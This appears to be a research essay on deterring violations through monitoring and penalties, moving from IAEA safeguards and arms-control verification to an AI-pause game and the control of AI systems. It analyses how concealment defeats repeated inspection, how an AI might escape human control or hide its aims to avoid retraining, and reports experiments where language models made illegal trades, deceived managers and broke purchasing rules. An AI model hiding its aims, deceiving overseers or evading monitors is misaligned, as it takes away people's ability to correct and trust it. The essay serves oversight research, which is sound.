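To decide what counts as early, the IAEA estimates the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is about seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and one to three weeks for pure compounds of them, such as oxides. It is one to three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further.

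These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process with dummy parts and assembled the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and put the finished weapon together. The IAEA uses the estimates to set how soon it must detect the removal of a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If an inspector visited a store of plutonium metal on the first of every month, the state would have about 30 days between visits, at least three times the conversion time. To detect a removal within the conversion time, visits alone would have to come about once a week.

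American arms-control debates in the 1980s dealt with a similar question. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traced an older standard of "adequate" verification to the doctrine that small changes in an already large military balance don't matter. The Reagan administration's standard of "effective" verification came from the doctrine that even a marginal advantage is valuable. SIPRI concluded that the only workable standard was to detect "militarily significant violations in time to make an appropriate response". Scientific American's *Getting Out of the Starting Block* (1989) held instead that an effective system should deter significant violations. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the other, as the arithmetic below shows.

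Under either standard, whether a violation matters depends on the nuclear balance. Ten hidden warheads change little between states that each have ten thousand, but they could be decisive if everyone else has given theirs up. Detecting them in time is useful only if somebody responds. Deep Cuts, a group of arms-control researchers, says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

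A schedule that suits ordinary violations can fail completely against an irreversible one. Rothenstein and Zamir consider a plant that pollutes a river, with one surprise inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end. The harm grows in proportion to how long the pollution goes undetected. If inspections never err, the best schedule puts the surprise visit at a random date no later than mid-August, because pollution that starts later can't last long before the year-end inspection. On average, the pollution then lasts 37 percent of the year. But suppose that five weeks of pollution would destroy the river for good. A plant that started in September would be certain to destroy it before the year-end inspection.

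### How much monitoring deters

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the deterrence condition with a response window in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper considers two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and either could secretly continue.

Each country's payoff depends on its chance of surviving, its share of control over the future and its costs. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth C = 2.5 to each country. A breakout, meaning a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, is worth T = 3.2 to the country that makes it, while the rival that waited gets S = 0.6. An open race is worth only R = 1.0 to each, mainly because Gan assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, against 10 percent under mutual restraint. T, C and R correspond to W, V and L in the formula for the deterrence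 threshold. R corresponds to L because a country caught in time loses its advantage and ends up in the race.

If a country breaks out, monitoring produces true findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. The response window lasts w months. The probability that no finding arrives within the window is exp(−mw), so the probability of detection in time is

p = 1 − exp(−mw).

With T, C and R in the deterrence threshold, the condition becomes

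1 − exp(−mw) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Solving this for mw gives

mw ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

In the example, the right-hand side is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so w is 12 and deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month. That rate gives a 32 percent chance of detection within the 12 months.

The calculation assumes that the other country will restart its own programme after a finding. It will do so only if the open race is better for it than waiting, that is, if R exceeds S. In Gan's comparison, a country that restarts regains a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and takes on 0.8 in extra development spending and extra danger to everything else it values. The threat to restart is therefore credible, though not by a wide margin. With the other numbers fixed, it would stop being credible if the chance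 of catastrophe in a race rose above about 53 percent.

Gan's own scenario for AI development is more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower violating the agreement, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The danger falls as both countries do safety research during the pause, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring at the example's cost can support the agreement from then until month 10.4. An agreement can therefore be hardest to enforce at the beginning, when a race would be most dangerous.

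### Deterring and protecting

At the level of monitoring that just deters, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold that probability below some tolerated level β, the inspectors need

mw ≥ ln(1/β).

The payoffs don't appear in this condition, so it applies whatever the violator wants. For a 12-month window, the amounts are as follows.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings needed per month | Compared with deterrence | Average time to a finding |
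|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 1 | 31 months |
| 10% | 0.19 | 6 times | 5.2 months |
| 1% | 0.38 | 12 times | 2.6 months |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 18 times | 1.7 months |

Reducing a breakout's chance of success to 1 percent takes about 12 times as much monitoring as deterrence does, which is more than the countries in the example would accept. Monitoring costs each country 27 for each finding per month, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so they will accept at most 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, a breakout would still succeed 51 percent of the time. The cost would have to fall to about a seventh of its current level for both countries to accept the monitoring needed for 1 percent.

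Which standard an inspector needs depends on how sure it is of the inspectee's calculation. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the inspectee has misjudged its prospects, or wants something the inspector hasn't thought of, and will break out regardless. The overall chance of a successful breakout is then 3.4 percent with monitoring at the deterrence level, and 0.05 percent with twelve times as much monitoring. Most inspectors would accept 3.4 percent if a breakout gave only a temporary advantage, but it may be far too high for a violation that nobody could reverse.

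### When the inspectee hides well

A vast gain seems much less of a problem in this model than under a fixed inspection method. If the gain T is a thousand times larger, at 3,200, the required mw rises from 0.383 to 7.67, which is only about 20 times as much monitoring. If T is a million times larger, it takes about 38 times as much. Each tenfold increase in T adds roughly 0.19 findings a month for a 12-month window.

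This assumes that each month of monitoring gives inspectors a new chance to detect a violation, independent of earlier months. Repeated inspections add little if whatever defeats one also defeats the next.

More frequent inspections may not expose several of the concealment methods the IAEA lists. A state can replace stolen fuel assemblies with dummies, falsify its records, or borrow material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. Dummies that pass a test once will probably pass it again, and if a plant borrows material for every inspection, inspectors will find the right amount however often they come.

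Inspectors face a similar limit in finding hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well they could enforce an international AI agreement as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, the research organisation Epoch AI located facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace most of the rest to an owner, but could not trace hundreds of thousands of chips or more.

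Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search becomes intractable as the facilities get smaller. A small site looks like an ordinary building, employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents. Satellites, informants and records therefore tend to fail together, and more satellite passes over the same roof won't help. The two researchers consider it more robust to track each new chip from the factory and keep it in a monitored building where an operator can cut the power. This deals with where the chips are, but an AI model running in a monitored building might still conceal the purpose of its work.

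Uncertainty about hiding can have a large effect even without a complete blind spot. Suppose neither side knows how well the inspectee can hide, and the true rate of findings follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. The chance that a breakout succeeds is then 1/(1 + mw) instead of exp(−mw). Deterrence now requires mw to be at least (T − C)/(C − R), which grows linearly with T.

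| Aim | Average findings needed per window if the rate is known | If the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deter, with T = 3.2 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Deter, with T = 3,200 | 7.7 | 2,132 |
| Keep a breakout's success to 1% | 4.6 | 99 |

The uncertainty hardly matters for the modest gain, but for the gain a thousand times larger, it means monitoring has to increase about 4,600 times instead of 20. The inspector is even worse off if the inspectee knows its own ability, because it will break out precisely when the true rate is low.

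These numbers depend on the assumed distribution, mostly on how likely the lowest detection rates are. If the inspectors could show that the true rate is never less than a tenth of the average, 77 findings per window would be enough to deter the larger gain, and 46 would keep the chance of success to 1 percent. A vast gain therefore needs only a little more monitoring if inspectors can establish a minimum detection rate against the inspectee's best concealment. They can do this by staging violations if the inspectee is about as capable as they are. Against a far more capable AI, staged violations would test only the concealment that humans, or the AI systems they trust, can devise.

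### A response window that shrinks

The window shrinks as a pause goes on. In Gan's scenario, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it closes the gap, which is why it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. But both countries keep installing computers during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up sooner, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

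| Month of the pause | Follower's window, in months | Findings per month to deter | Findings per month to keep success to 1% | Do both countries accept the cost of deterrence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.80 | No |

A fixed standard of timeliness can therefore go out of date. Detecting a violation within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the ten months were up. Since the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, the agreement needs a detection window of at least 6.89 months, and the window falls below that at month 18.9.

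The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the planned end of the 36-month pause is too close for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile. Cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart after a finding or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. A verified promise by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

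The result also depends on what makes a breakout decisive. Gan counts a breakout as decisive when the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in his scenario, a leader that detects nothing and waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is much slower. So a follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is worth having in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers. Between two equally advanced countries, any secret progress puts the violator ahead at once, so Gan asks how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can't work at all, and if it takes twelve, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

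These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He assumes that findings are always true, so there are no false alarms, and he covers a single round of decisions instead of a long relationship. The parties being inspected are also governments. A government caught cheating falls back into a race that it can survive, and its rival can roughly estimate how fast it will catch up. With an AI, humans may not know what it would fall back to if caught or how long their own window is.

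The formula works for any unit of time, so it gives an idea of how quickly monitoring would have to notice an attempt by a faster inspectee. Suppose an AI needed 12 hours to get beyond human control and had the same payoffs as the countries in the example. Monitoring that took an average of 31 hours to notice an attempt would deter the AI, but limiting its chance of success to 1 percent would require an average of 2.6 hours. If people needed six of the 12 hours to decide what to do and shut the system down, the average for a 1 percent chance would have to be 1.3 hours.

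## How large a penalty can be

An inspector who cannot make detection more likely can try a heavier penalty instead. Suppose W is 20 and V is 10. If a caught violator ends up with 0, the deterrence threshold is 50 percent. If the penalty leaves it with −80, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

### Fewer checks and heavier fines

Economists trace the trade-off between the size of a fine and the chance of detection to Becker's 1968 article on crime. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) with a fine of $4,000 that offenders have a 25 percent chance of paying. The expected cost is $1,000, the same as for a fine of $10,000 with a 10 percent chance. Offenders who care only about the average outcome behave the same way under both, but the heavier fine needs much less police work. The state can therefore keep raising the fine and cutting detection until the fine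 reaches the most an offender can pay.

Polinsky and Shavell also give reasons to set a lower fine. People who dislike risk suffer more from a rare, heavy fine than from a frequent, light one, and some of the people fined will be innocent. Because the innocent usually far outnumber the guilty, protecting them can justify a much lower fine.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a sharper version of this result for firms that audit applicants. A firm that ignores the harm to people it wrongly accuses will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and as few audits as possible. But if society counts this harm, and the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on the gain from cheating. If the gain doubles, the auditor should keep the same penalty and detect twice as many cheats. For a large enough gain, this rule would require the auditor to detect every cheat.

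A heavier penalty can also weaken the inspector's reason to check. In the solver-and-auditor model of Agarwal and colleagues, suppose the solver gains 0.5 from a bad answer, and the auditor gains 1 for catching one, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses a further 0.3 for each false alarm. If the gap between the solver's reward for a good answer and its punishment for a bad one is 1, the two sides are in balance when the auditor checks 50 percent of answers. If the gap is 5, the auditor checks only 10 percent. Either way, 69 percent of the answers are good, because that share depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 5 would raise that share to 92 percent.

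In this example, the heavier penalty reduces the number of audits but does not increase compliance. An inspector who commits to an inspection rate in advance avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep adjusting the rewards during training, partly because the balance is unstable.

### Violators who cannot pay

A fine cannot usefully exceed what the offender owns. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that if an offender's wealth is less than the harm, the best fine takes all of that wealth and still deters too little. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof".

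In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the utility can't lose more than its $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't.

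Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant would cost $5 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected harm is $50 million, but the utility expects to pay only $1 million. If the plant is $2 million cheaper than a coal plant, the utility will build it. It will also forgo safety equipment that costs $800,000 and halves the risk, because the equipment would spare the public $25 million in expected harm but save the utility only $500,000.

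Shavell found that whether the utility buys the equipment depends on the liability rule. It won't buy the equipment if it must pay for every accident, but if it owes nothing once it has taken proper care, the $800,000 purchase is worthwhile because it removes the whole $1 million of expected liability. Likewise, an inspectee with little to lose is easier to deter if complying makes it completely safe from punishment. False alarms are therefore particularly damaging when the penalty is small compared with the gain.

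Shavell considers several remedies, each with a drawback.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Make risky parties buy full liability insurance | If the insurer can't observe how careful they are, they may take less care than before |
| Require a minimum level of assets | This excludes some parties that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause |
| Make others liable, such as parents, employers or shareholders | This works only if they have assets and can control the party |
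| Regulate safety directly | The regulator may not know which precautions to require |
| Threaten prison | Prison is expensive for society |

The obvious party to make liable for an AI system is the company that runs it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) recommend fining the employer when an employee can't pay. But they also say that an employer may be unable to control its staff if it can threaten only lower pay or dismissal, and that prison may then be needed for the employee as well. Fining an AI company would give it a reason to inspect its systems, but the company would still have to find a penalty that would deter the system itself.

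### What an AI system can lose

A penalty deters an AI only if the AI would rather avoid it. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any long-term aim gives a system reasons to stay in existence, keep that aim and acquire resources. A system with such an aim would probably want to avoid most of the losses described below, but one that cares only about finishing its present task might want to avoid few of them.

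| What humans could take away | It is a loss to a system that | It is little or no loss to a system that |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | still has work to do towards its aim | has finished, or can get computing power elsewhere |
| Access to tools, data and networks | needs them for its plans | can achieve its aim by persuading the people who use it |
| Deployment | wants to affect the world through its users | expects its successor to share its aims |
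| Its current goals, through retraining | cares what its later versions will do | cares only about the present task, or expects retraining anyway |
| Its existence | must survive to achieve its aim | has other copies, or an aim that doesn't depend on survival |
| A deposit | has a use for whatever it deposited | has no use for it |
| A promised reward | believes that humans will pay | doubts the promise |

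The penalty can be much larger if humans delete every copy of a system instead of only the one they catch. Suppose 1,000 copies share one aim and would together achieve an outcome worth 10 by complying, while a successful violation is worth 20. If humans delete only the copy they catch, the loss is about 0.01, and the chance of detection must be at least 99.9 percent to deter the violation. If they delete every copy, the loss is 10 and the threshold falls to 50 percent. Punishing a group of people this way would be unfair, since most of them had done nothing, but a system that cares about its aim and not about any particular copy would lose little if only one were deleted. Deleting every copy would also deprive humans of the other 999, which they rely on.

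This assumes that the copies share an aim. If each copy cared about its own survival or its own task, deleting the one that broke the rules would be a heavy penalty.

A system also loses less from shutdown when it expects to be retired soon. If each month of operation is worth 1 to it and a successful violation is worth 20, the detection threshold is 50 percent for a system with 10 months left and 95 percent for a system with one month left. Deterrence therefore weakens as a fixed retirement date approaches, unless the system expects its successor to continue its work and humans would punish the successor too.

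Retraining can reduce violations in two ways. During training, if the trainers notice a violation, they can update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make further violations less likely, whether or not the model minds. The threat of retraining works only on a system that foresees it and cares about what its later versions will aim at. A system that cares a great deal about this has a strong reason to avoid getting caught, either by complying or by hiding its aims better.

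Humans could in principle do more than take things away. They could use their resources against the system's aims, for instance by destroying what it had built, and L would then be lower than the value of shutdown. But they would have to know the aims, and they would do damage if some of those aims were good. Penalties may also matter less as the system grows, since Mohseni finds that the losses humans can impose shrink relative to a growing AI's output.

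### Experiments with language models

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of simulated share trading. Under pressure from its managers, GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from them. Strong instructions against such behaviour reduced the deception but did not end it.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests penalties more directly. The researchers gave 12 language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges, a purchase covered by an environmental regulation. The two suppliers with the required certificate charged at least $5,200, while the cheapest one without it charged $2,800, so complying cost $2,400 more. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the description of enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times.

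| Enforcement | Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Expected fine, by the researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not mentioned | none | none |
| Weak | "unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 |
| Medium | "possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| Strong | "likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 |

When the rule required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models always complied. Adding the weak fine made several of them comply less. The drop was often larger when the prompt mentioned only that a regulation covered such purchases. The table shows compliance, in percent, for the five models with the largest reported drops under that softer wording.

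| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", weak fine | Softer wording, no fine | Softer wording, weak fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A fine that is too small can be worse than none. Under the stricter wording, Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent when the fine was large and an audit likely, as the deterrence condition predicts. Other models hardly responded to fines. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied under the stricter wording, with or without the weak fine.

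Each combination has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. A more basic limit is that the fine would fall on the company, so the experiment shows how models weigh their employer's money against a rule, not how they would weigh a loss of their own. Penalties also mattered less than some other pressures. When an employee said the purchase was urgent, compliance under the softer wording and the weak fine fell to 9 percent or less in every model.

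Telling the assistants that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 percent. The news of the fine may have made enforcement seem more likely, or it may have made the rule seem more serious.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compares a game in which punishment is transparent with versions in which it is hidden or anonymous. Grok deceived in none of the cases with transparent punishment and in 4.3 percent of those with anonymous punishment. Qwen deceived in about 21 percent of cases with both kinds of punishment, and DeepSeek never deceived.

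In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contribute tokens to a common pool. Letting them punish each other raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models tended to punish the players who contributed more, so the penalties gave little reason to contribute.

Some models avoid enforcement when they can. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) lets models choose between a group that can punish members who don't contribute and one that can't. Among the best models without special training in reasoning, over 92.9 percent of agents joined the group with punishment. According to a summary in *PAVE* (2026) of what appears to be the same study, the reasoning models systematically chose the group without enforcement and exploited it.

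There is also some evidence that models respond more to gains than to threats. In the tool-use tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), offering an incentive produced the most deception in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. In *CheatBench* (2026), adding "Don't cheat!" to the task often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others, but this is weak evidence about detection because the researchers did not control which agents became suspicious.

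Few studies vary the size of the penalty. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) either let the model set the size of punishments or fixed it at three or six times what the punisher gave up. Defectors took over the population when the model decided. But the agents were following assigned strategies, so the result is weak evidence of how models themselves weigh penalties. In *Law in Silico* (2025), models simulating people commit fewer crimes as the stated consequences grow, and none when the prompt includes "serious consequences likely". That phrase combines the chance of punishment with its severity, as do the enforcement levels of Okamoto and colleagues.

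No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 varies the stated chance of being caught and the stated penalty independently. A test of Becker's trade-off would compare, for example, a 25 percent chance of a $4,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fine. If models complied equally often in both cases, a heavier penalty could make up for a lower chance of detection, but not if they responded mainly to the word "unlikely".

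### When a small breach costs everything

If every breach carries the heaviest possible penalty, the penalty gives an offender no reason to choose a lesser breach over a worse one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. He used the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a more serious offence more heavily.

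Stigler also noticed that many small offences are riskier than one large one. If each theft has a 10 percent chance of leading to a conviction, ten thefts have a 65 percent chance of leading to at least one, while a single large theft has only a 10 percent chance. Criminals therefore have a strong incentive to make a few very large attempts. Heavier penalties for larger crimes counteract this incentive, and so does tighter security around valuable targets such as Fort Knox.

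Shutdown after any breach is an AI system's equivalent of losing a hand for $5. Suppose W is 20, V is 10, L is 0 and inspectors catch 60 percent of violations. The threshold is 50 percent, so inspection deters. If the system then commits a small breach, perhaps by mistake, it has a 60 percent chance of being caught and shut down even if it complies from then on, so V falls to 4. The threshold rises to 80 percent, and inspection no longer deters a much larger violation.

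If the penalty for the small breach were only 1, V would fall to 9.4 and the threshold would rise to just 53 percent, so inspection would still deter. But a lighter penalty may fail to prevent small breaches, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998) warn. If the system gains 0.5 from a breach and keeps it, the penalty must be at least 0.83 at this detection rate, so a penalty of 1 is enough. A breach that brings 3 requires a penalty of 5. A system that committed such a breach anyway would expect to lose 3 from the penalty, which would lower V to 7 and raise the threshold to 65 percent, above what the inspectors can achieve.

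The same inspection often covers both serious and minor offences. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a police officer at the roadside may see drivers littering as well as speeding. If the officer's presence makes detection likely enough to deter the worst offence, the fines for minor ones can be lower. Overseers who read everything an AI system does can similarly detect both serious and minor offences. The state can also make detection likelier for the worst offences, for instance by assigning more police to kidnappings in which the victim dies.

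Humans may still have good reason to shut down a system after a small breach, because the breach may reveal dangerous aims. But the system may escalate while it knows about the breach and the humans don't. Quick detection shortens this interval. Promising mild treatment to a system that reports its own breach could remove its reason to escalate, if it believed the promise, but a system with dangerous aims might use the promise to avoid shutdown.

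### Deposits and promised rewards

A deposit is something valuable that the inspectee hands over in advance and forfeits if it violates, so the inspector doesn't have to find and seize anything afterwards. Suppose again that W is 20 and V is 10, and that a caught violator could keep 6 out of the inspector's reach. The threshold is then 71 percent. If the 6 is on deposit with someone else, a caught violator ends up with 0 and the threshold falls to 50 percent.

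But a deposit doesn't increase what the inspectee has to lose. If humans could already take all 10, moving 6 into a deposit would change nothing. A fixed deposit, like any fixed penalty, also deters less as the prize grows.

Humans could instead promise a reward for compliance. A reward of 4 raises V to 14 and lowers the threshold from 50 to 30 percent. An extra penalty of 4 would lower it only to 42 percent. The reward has this advantage only if an undetected violator doesn't also collect it. Otherwise W would be 24 and the threshold would also be 42 percent. Rewards are therefore most useful against violations that would end the arrangement, such as an escape from human control.

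Both methods require the system to value what humans offer and to believe that humans will honor the agreement. A deposit also has to be out of the system's reach, or the system could take it back as part of the violation. Whoever holds the deposit should not profit from keeping it, since that would give them a reason to report false violations.

Today's AI systems own nothing they could deposit, though Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal for AI rights would change that. Shavell illustrates his objection to minimum asset requirements with a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some operators who would be willing to pay $100,000 and take reasonable care. Requiring a large deposit from every AI system could likewise exclude useful systems that pose little danger.

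### Heavy damages for near misses

A penalty for a catastrophe is useless if nobody can pay it or no court survives to impose it. A penalty for risky behaviour can be smaller and be imposed before any harm occurs. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm stores chemicals in a poor tank that has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A fine that applies only after a spill would have to be $10 million, which the firm may not have. A fine for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures, need only be $1 million.

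The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed something similar for AI companies. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system caused a limited harm that could have become a catastrophe too large to insure. If such a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and there are 100 near misses for each one, damages of $10 billion per near miss would make the company bear the full expected cost. If only half of the near misses were detected, the damages would have to be $20 billion each.

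The calculation depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, which nobody knows. If there were one near miss for each catastrophe, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, and most companies would be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay. Large damages also give companies a stronger reason to hide near misses, and if fewer come to light, the damages have to rise again. A company that already owes more than it owns has little reason to prevent another near miss.

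Damages also affect the AI system only through the company, which they can push to test more carefully or delay a release. If the company responds by shutting down any system that causes a near miss, the problem of marginal deterrence returns, because a system that has caused one and expects humans to discover it has less to lose by doing something worse. A system that complies until it can win would cause no near misses, so a court would have nothing to penalise.

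## Whether the penalty would be imposed

A heavy penalty deters only if the inspectee expects somebody to impose it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US government's arms control agency, made this point when Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and most of the debate was about how to detect a secret test. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would probably not deter a state unless it also feared consequences that outweighed its gains.

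Fred Iklé returned to the question in 1961 in *Foreign Affairs*. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A violator might discourage a response by threatening war, circumvent an embargo by buying through a neighbour, or absorb one by letting its population bear the shortages. Discouraging a response lowers p, because p includes only the violations that somebody answers in time. Circumventing or absorbing a response raises L, the payoff of a violator who is caught.

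### Restoring the balance or going beyond it

Iklé considered world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, and two kinds of military response. One kind, restorative measures, brings back the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. For instance, if one side tests in secret, the other starts testing too. Iklé summed up the violator's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the violator gains if nobody notices and is otherwise back where it started.

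This holds for a violator that gets little from the agreement. Suppose a successful violation is worth 20 and the earlier balance is worth 0. If the agreement is worth 1 to the violator, a restorative response deters only when p is at least 95 percent. If the agreement is worth 10, p need only be 50 percent. Gan's model of a pause in AI development relies entirely on restoration, and modest monitoring is enough in that model because both countries find the race much worse than the pause.

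Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé expected a detected violation to remove doubts about the violator's intentions, leading the injured country to give up restraint and build up its forces. If this buildup left the violator with a payoff of −20, the threshold for an agreement worth 1 would fall from 95 to 48 percent. But the injured country would have to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race, so a government has more reason to avoid punitive measures even though they deter better.

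A state may not even respond to a violation by restoring its own banned weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that it would not rebuild them in response to Russia's violation of the ban.

Iklé doubted that governments would respond firmly. An injured government might put its long-term policies ahead of answering a past violation. The public forgets quickly, and it supports a penalty only if the evidence looks authoritative and impartial. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, whom an inspector most needs to deter.

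By 2001, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with permanent bodies to deal with violations, and the United Nations Security Council had become the last resort for enforcing the main treaties. The worst violators were small states, which should have been easier to punish than a nuclear superpower. But Roberts found that states had little interest in violations that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. He found few cases in which a violating state returned to compliance without a change of regime, and concluded that the problem had hardly changed.

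### The punisher's choice

One can test whether a penalty is credible by starting with the punisher's decision after a violation and working backwards. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) does this for a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. If the AI steals the zinc, the humans can either do nothing or take it back and punish the AI, for example with a fine, a cap on its computing power or the loss of its internet access.

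The table shows the game with illustrative numbers. C is what it costs the humans to recover the zinc and punish the AI.

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 10 | 50 |
| The AI steals it and the humans do nothing | 20 | −100 |
| The AI steals it and the humans respond | −90 | −C |

If C is 60, the humans respond to a theft, because losing 60 is better than losing 100. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, since buying yields 10 and stealing yields −90. If C is 140, the humans don't respond to a theft. Stealing then yields 20, so the AI steals.

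The penalty is credible only if C is less than the harm from letting the violation pass. This condition does not depend on how much the AI would lose, so a penalty ten times heavier would deter no better if C remained at 140. It might even deter less, because C often rises with the severity of the penalty.

Thompson concludes that even a misaligned AI would follow the law as long as sanctions were credible, and that humans might sensibly tolerate some small thefts. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions that humans always notice a theft and that their response always works.

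The humans also get the zinc back. If the AI has already used it up, they have lost 100 whatever they do, and punishing the AI would lose them another 60. They will not punish this theft unless they expect more and want to discourage them. A violator that keeps its gain is therefore harder to deter, because the penalty alone has to outweigh the gain and the victims benefit less from imposing it. After a decisive violation, the victims cannot even hope to discourage another one.

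Sanctions can also fail. For an AI too strong to punish, Thompson assumes that humans who try anyway lose both the zinc and the cost of trying. Under this assumption and the earlier numbers, a response that costs 60 is worth attempting only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of working. If a failed attempt would also provoke retaliation that costs the humans another 100, the chance must be above 80 percent.

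Humans could make the penalty automatic, for instance by installing a switch that cuts an AI's power whenever a monitor signals a violation. The AI would then have no reason to wonder whether humans would impose the penalty. But a false alarm would also trigger the switch. If the designers let an operator cancel the shutdown to avoid this, the AI could again hope that the operator would back down.

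### From detection to effect

A violator is penalized only if somebody detects the violation, proves it to the people whose support a response needs, and decides to act, and the action takes effect. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time once the earlier ones have, p is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If a penalized violator loses the gain and also pays a penalty of 90, violations are worth committing when the gain exceeds about 172. An inspector who considered only the 90 percent chance of detection would expect to deter violations with gains of up to 810.

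| Chance that each step succeeds | p | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 66% | 172 |
| Detection certain, 90% at the other steps | 73% | 242 |
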